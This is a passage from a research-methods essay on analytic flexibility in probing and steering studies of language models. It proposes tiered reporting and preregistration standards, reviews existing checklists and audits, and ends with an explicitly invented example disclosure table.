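The problem with circuit size can arise whenever the analysis itself picks something that affects the conclusion. In a probing multiverse, each specification may select its own layer. If the claim names a layer, the flip rate then partly measures disagreement about layers. In steering, a rule that raises the coefficient until the text deteriorates gives each vector a different strength. Researchers can report results separately for each layer or strength and compare them with results from random vectors or shuffled labels at the same layer or strength.

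Discarded settings are likely to matter more in steering than in probing, because steering researchers often drop settings that produce incoherent text. If one layer loses most of its strong settings and another loses none, comparing the two layers will mean comparing weak steering with strong steering. Said and colleagues' check for sentence length caused similar losses in a probing study.

The ablation argument also applies to removing a direction from a model's activations. Setting the component along that direction to zero can remove information that every prompt shares, while setting it to its average keeps that information. A behaviour might therefore survive one intervention and fail under the other.

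Other lessons depend on circuits being sets of parts. An ordinary linear probe or steering vector has one number for every dimension of the activations, so it has no size that could limit its similarity to another. Cosine similarity is the nearest equivalent to overlap, and it can mislead in a similar way, as Venkatesh and Kurapath showed with steering vectors. The 73.2% figure doesn't carry over to probes or steering vectors, because it depends on how the program divided circuits into statements.

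## What a paper should report

All researchers can list the choices behind a result, even though few could run 15,840 specifications for every paper. How much more they should do depends on how general their claim is and who will rely on it.

### Three tiers

Each tier of the standard below adds to the ones before it. The first is mostly record-keeping. The second requires extra runs to vary the choices that changed results most in earlier studies. The third requires a full multiverse analysis, with a plan that the researchers publish in advance.

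| Tier | What researchers report | Hidden fragility it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Every paper | Every choice, including software defaults | A result that depends on a setting nobody mentioned |
| | Alternatives tried, number of runs, and discarded runs | A lucky result picked from many |
| | The data used to choose each setting | A score inflated by choosing on the test data |
| | Uncertainty over items, with related items kept together | A result that rests on a few questions or on near copies |
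| | Uncertainty over random seeds | A result from one lucky run |
| 2. General claims | Two or more sets of contrast prompts | A direction that tracks wording instead of the concept |
| | Test data from a second source | A probe that recognises the dataset |
| | Several layers, or several rules for choosing one | An effect confined to one layer |
| | For steering, at least two strengths, with side effects | A ranking of methods that reverses at another strength |
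| | A second model, if the claim covers more than one | An effect peculiar to one model |
| 3. Safety or regulatory evidence | A public, dated preregistration | A claim, grid or threshold that changed after the results |
| | The full grid, including discarded specifications | Combinations in which the conclusion fails |
| | A fixed rule for turning results into a conclusion | A favourable reading of mixed results |

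Some papers already meet parts of the first tier. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* states its rule for choosing a probing layer in one sentence that specifies the type of probe, the metric and how to break ties (take the earliest layer). *LocUS* (2026), a steering study, lists the coefficients tried, from 0.25 to 4, and says the researchers used validation data to choose one for each method, model and task. It also discloses that they set one number by hand.

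*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) is much vaguer about strength. Its researchers chose weak, intermediate and strong coefficients by the "overall quality of steered outputs", without making clear who judged the quality or how many coefficients they compared. The paper is better on seeds, reporting that a second seed produced broadly similar concepts but a different number of vectors. *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-time Stiefel Activation Steering* (2026) uses a single seed throughout but explains how the researchers chose the layer. They averaged each layer's rank on five metrics, using a 10% sample of each dataset. A reader would also want to know whether the final test excluded that 10%.

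The multiverse in the second tier can be small. Two sets of contrast prompts, three layers, two strengths and two sources of test questions make 24 sets of steered answers, and scoring them with two judges gives 48 specifications. Testing several models is not a substitute for varying these choices. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) tested whether an irrelevant number in a question pulls a language model's answer towards it, as it does with people. Across 2,430 specifications, the effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. A researcher could therefore report that three models from different families all showed the human bias, and the claim would sound robust even if most other specifications did not show it.

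In the third tier, the preregistration names one main specification as well as the full grid. A regulator could then apply something like the filability rule, which sets how many specifications must agree.

### What existing proposals leave out

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes the most demanding existing workflow. Researchers first specify the behaviour they want to explain, the kinds of explanation they will allow, and how they will measure error. They report how much error remains in the best explanation and whether other explanations fit the evidence equally well. They then estimate uncertainty, compare the result with null models such as random networks, and state whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic.

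The workflow's step on uncertainty has a gap because varying the analysis is only one of several ways to complete the step. Researchers could resample their test questions, report a narrow interval and never try a second layer. The workflow also doesn't include a list of what they tried and dropped, and preregistration appears only among the ideas for future work.

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) propose a public platform for checking findings after publication. Their motivating case is a pair of peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right, but the first two had used methods too different to compare directly. On the platform, researchers would post replications, negative results and criticisms, and gradually turn the lessons into guidelines. Lan and colleagues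 warn that passing a checklist can give a "false sense of rigor", so they want the guidelines to inform an auditor's judgement without determining it.

Their sample guidelines barely cover analytic flexibility in probing and steering. They advise probing researchers to follow up with an intervention and steering researchers to test on diverse benchmarks. To counter cherry-picking, they recommend using random or complete data and reporting negative cases, which addresses the selection of examples but not of layers. They do recognise the problem in circuit discovery, noting that a different metric can change which components look important. The omission is partly deliberate, because they want the research community to write the detailed rules.

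NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, rejects submissions that lack its checklist. Three of the 16 questions in the 2026 version are relevant to researchers' flexibility. They cover the settings and how researchers chose them, the error bars and what variation they include, and the computing resources. Researchers should also disclose whether the project took more compute than the reported experiments, for example because of failed runs.

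A paper could satisfy all three by stating that its researchers chose the layer on validation data, ran five seeds and used twice the reported compute. A reader still wouldn't know how many layers, prompts or metrics they had tried, or what results the others gave. The checklist doesn't mention alternative analyses or preregistration. Older checklists cover the search in more detail. One from McGill University includes the range of settings considered and the exact number of runs. ACL's *Reproducibility Checklist*, from a 2021 conference on language processing, includes both, plus summary statistics for results that involve many experiments.

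### What happened to 47 registered designs

*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026), a much larger project than Aamir and Bin Adil's preregistered study, shows how hard it can be to keep a paper consistent with its plans. It tested whether a steering coefficient has the same effect in ordinary chat as when the model works as an agent with tools. For each model, Pinto estimated the coefficient at which steering reached half its full effect in each setting and took the difference. An automated research system wrote the preregistrations, ran the experiments and scored the outcomes, while Pinto chose the questions and decided what to claim.

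An audit found that an early draft of the methods cited only 10 of the 44 designs then registered. Even with looser matching, 31 had no description anywhere a reviewer would look. An existing check did not catch this because it tested only whether each registered rule had a recorded outcome. The final register accounts for all 47 designs, although the main text gives the count as 45 of 45, presumably from an earlier version. The methods appendix describes 25 of the 47, two are infrastructure, and two are studies that Pinto registered but did not run. Only companion documents describe the other 18, so someone who reads only the paper will miss them.

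A second audit covered 299 registered decision rules. For two of them, the study was complete but had no code that could record either possible outcome. The code was added later and both predictions held, but Pinto acknowledges that the data were visible by then.

Because Pinto reports results under both the registered rule and the one used in the main analysis, readers can see that one departure from the plan affects a main conclusion. Two of the preregistrations excluded the strongest coefficients, at which the difference between chat and agent was no longer distinguishable from the difference with random vectors. The main analysis kept them. In that analysis, Llama-3.1-8B was the only model in a valid comparison that clearly needed a larger coefficient as an agent, by 1.01 (95% interval 0.78 to 1.27). Under the registered rule, the estimate is 1.35, but the interval (−0.03 to 1.59) includes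 zero. The claim that the shift goes in different directions in different models therefore depends on a result that is uncertain under the registered rule. However, at least 93% of 56 alternative specifications agreed on the direction of the shift in every valid case, which supports the claim.

The preregistrations were most useful when a prediction failed. One of Pinto's measures had ranked the earlier shifts perfectly, so Pinto registered a forecast that Gemma-3-12B would need a larger coefficient as an agent than in chat. It needed only 62% of the chat coefficient, and the paper reports the forecast as refuted. Without a dated forecast, Pinto could easily have adjusted the measure to fit the new model and presented it as a success.

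A preregistration also needs a date that outsiders can check. In *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), the researchers froze the plan for one study on 26 October 2026 and published its hash, a code that changes if anyone edits the file. A reader who receives the plan can confirm that it matches the hash. But only the researchers' private repository records the time, so the reader has to trust that the plan came before the data. Depositing the plan in a public registry would solve this.

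Steering researchers could adapt Vaccaro's template, which covers the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the main outcome, the statistical test and the treatment of refusals. If a language model scores the answers, researchers also specify that model's version and instructions. For steering, they would need to add the layer, the vector and the coefficient.

### What selective reporting could have done in psychology

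Other researchers can reanalyse a preregistered study's data as if it had no plan, to estimate how much bias the plan may have prevented. In *Meta-Analyzing the Multiverse*, Olsson-Collentine, van Aert and colleagues (2023) did this for ten projects in which many laboratories had run the same preregistered experiment. They counted each outcome in each laboratory as a separate study, which gave 294 studies from 211 samples and 14 outcomes. They then varied how to exclude participants and compute scores, which typically gave thousands of results per study.

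In 205 of the 294 studies, none of the results was significant in the predicted direction. Selective reporting is therefore harder than the number of specifications suggests, at least with these choices and with effects that were mostly close to zero. But the other 89 studies could still distort the averages. If every laboratory had reported its most significant result in the predicted direction, the average effect across laboratories would have risen by 0.10 to 0.48 standard deviations for outcomes measured in those units.

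The largest increase, from −0.03 to 0.45, was in an experiment on whether people cooperate more under time pressure. The choice that mattered most was whether to exclude participants who missed the time limit. Excluding them is debatable because people who answer quickly may differ from those who don't, so the exclusion can undo the random assignment. Part of the increase may therefore come from an option that a stricter grid would have left out.

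Larger samples gave little protection, since the spread of results within a study was almost unrelated to its sample size. Standard corrections for publication bias didn't help either.

The effect of a given choice often failed to replicate. In an experiment on self-control, two laboratories followed the same protocol, but the accuracy cut-off for participants changed the result most in one and the rule for outliers changed it most in the other. Much of this difference is probably sampling noise. A multiverse analysis of one dataset can therefore show that a result is fragile without reliably identifying the choice responsible. Researchers who find that layer matters most should check this on new items before they stop varying the other choices in future analyses. Probing may be more predictable, since the choice of instructions mattered most in both models that Natarajan and colleagues tested.

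Olsson-Collentine and colleagues recommend preregistering one preferred analysis and reporting a multiverse alongside it. They argue that most options are not exactly equivalent and that most researchers have a preference. If the options were interchangeable, a preferred analysis would make little sense.

### Exploration, compute and box-ticking

Exploratory researchers often begin without a hypothesis, so they have nothing to preregister and no claim to test under different analysis choices. *The Dead Salmons* exempts such work from its framework. Under the three tiers, exploratory work has to meet only the first. As Vaccaro points out, a researcher who tries fifteen prompts before choosing one may have done nothing wrong, but readers need to know about the other prompts, because the chosen one may be the one that gave the expected pattern. The objection has some force even here, since people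 playing with a model in a notebook won't log every run. A rough count, such as "about 40 runs over six layers", would still be far more informative than no count.

The compute required depends on the tier. The first tier needs little more than a few extra seeds. For the second, generating 24 sets of steered answers from a 70-billion-parameter model would take about four GPU-hours at the speed reported in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*. *The Dead Salmons* argues that null comparisons also take little compute, because several need at most one extra pass through the model. That is true for probes, but testing a random steering vector takes as much compute as testing a real one.

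Researchers can also save compute on tuning. Hundia and colleagues ranked layers by how well they separated the two sets of activations, then steered only at the best-ranked ones. For written answers, with vectors that averaged activations over tokens, the top-ranked layer gave a median of 89% of the improvement at the best layer, and the top three gave 100%. These took 5 and 15 runs respectively instead of 110, which would leave at least 95 for other axes. The shortcut was less reliable with vectors built in other ways. It also doesn't show how badly the other layers do, so it can't replace a layer axis when the claim covers a range of layers.

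The full grid in the third tier may take a lot of compute, but few papers would need it. A few hundred GPU-hours is little to ask of a company that wants a regulator to accept a steering method as a safeguard.

The hardest objection to answer is that reporting requirements can become box-ticking. Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, traces how the NeurIPS question on the stability of results grew from a reasonable request into a longer set of statistical rules, and calls this "statistics creep". By 2026 the question had nine guidelines, including one on error bars for asymmetric distributions. A researcher could follow all nine and produce a correct error bar over seeds, even though the choice of layer affected the result far more.

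Asking for facts instead of a yes or no makes empty answers harder to give. A reviewer can compare "We tried five layers and chose 14 on these 50 questions" with the code. Such a statement can still be false or incomplete, and automated checks can fail too. The first version of Pinto's second audit reported no problems because its matching was so loose that it paired 40 outcomes with code that could not produce them. Lan and colleagues are right that a completed form doesn't prove quality, but it does give critics something specific to check.

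### A completed disclosure table

In the invented study below, researchers set out to show that adding a "doubt" vector makes a 32-layer chat model express more doubt when it answers health questions. They met the first two tiers but not the third. Their main result was clear, but they narrowed the claim to exam questions because of the multiverse analysis.

| Item | Entry | Alternatives, reasons and details |
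|---|---|---|
| Claim | The vector makes this model express more doubt on health exam questions | Originally all health questions; narrowed after the multiverse |
| Model | Exact version, run with 16-bit numbers | No other model; the claim covers only this one |
| Contrast prompts | Set A, 200 pairs | Set B, 200 pairs by another writer; both in the multiverse |
| Extraction position | Average over the answer | End of the prompt; weaker in pilot runs |
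| Estimator | Mean difference | None; standard method |
| Layer | 14 | 10, 12, 16 and 18; 14 did best on validation questions |
| Normalisation | Vector keeps its length | None; a coefficient of 1 adds one mean difference |
| Coefficient | 1 | 0.5, 1.5 and 2; 1 did best among coherent validation runs |
| Tokens steered | Every answer token | None; software default |
| Decoding | Sampling at temperature 0.7 | None; copied from an earlier paper |
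| Outcome measure | Doubt score from 0 to 100 | Counting phrases such as "I'm not sure"; missed paraphrases |
| Judge | Language model A | Language model B; both in the multiverse |
| Coherence limit | 80 out of 100 | None; copied from an earlier paper |
| Baseline | Unsteered model | Five random vectors of equal length; a prompt asking for doubt |
| Selection data | 50 validation questions | None of them in the test sets |
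| Steered runs | 59: 6 pilot, 20 validation, 24 multiverse, 4 extra seeds, 5 random vectors | 7 validation runs discarded as incoherent |
| Main result | Doubt up 9.4 points on 300 exam questions (95% interval 7.1 to 11.7) | Random vectors: −1.2 to 1.9 points; prompt: 14.6 points |
| Seeds | Five, with increases from 8.8 to 10.1 points | Interval above comes from resampling questions |
| Side effects | Coherence down from 96 to 88 | Accuracy down from 71% to 69% |
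| Multiverse | 48 specifications | 2 contrast sets, 3 layers (10, 14, 18), 2 coefficients (0.5, 1), 2 question sources, 2 judges |
| Multiverse result | Doubt rose in 36, was unclear in 10 and fell in 2; modal share 0.75, flip rate 0.40 | Rose in 24 of 24 on exam questions, 12 of 24 on users' questions |
| Preregistration | None | The narrowed claim still needs a test on new exam questions |
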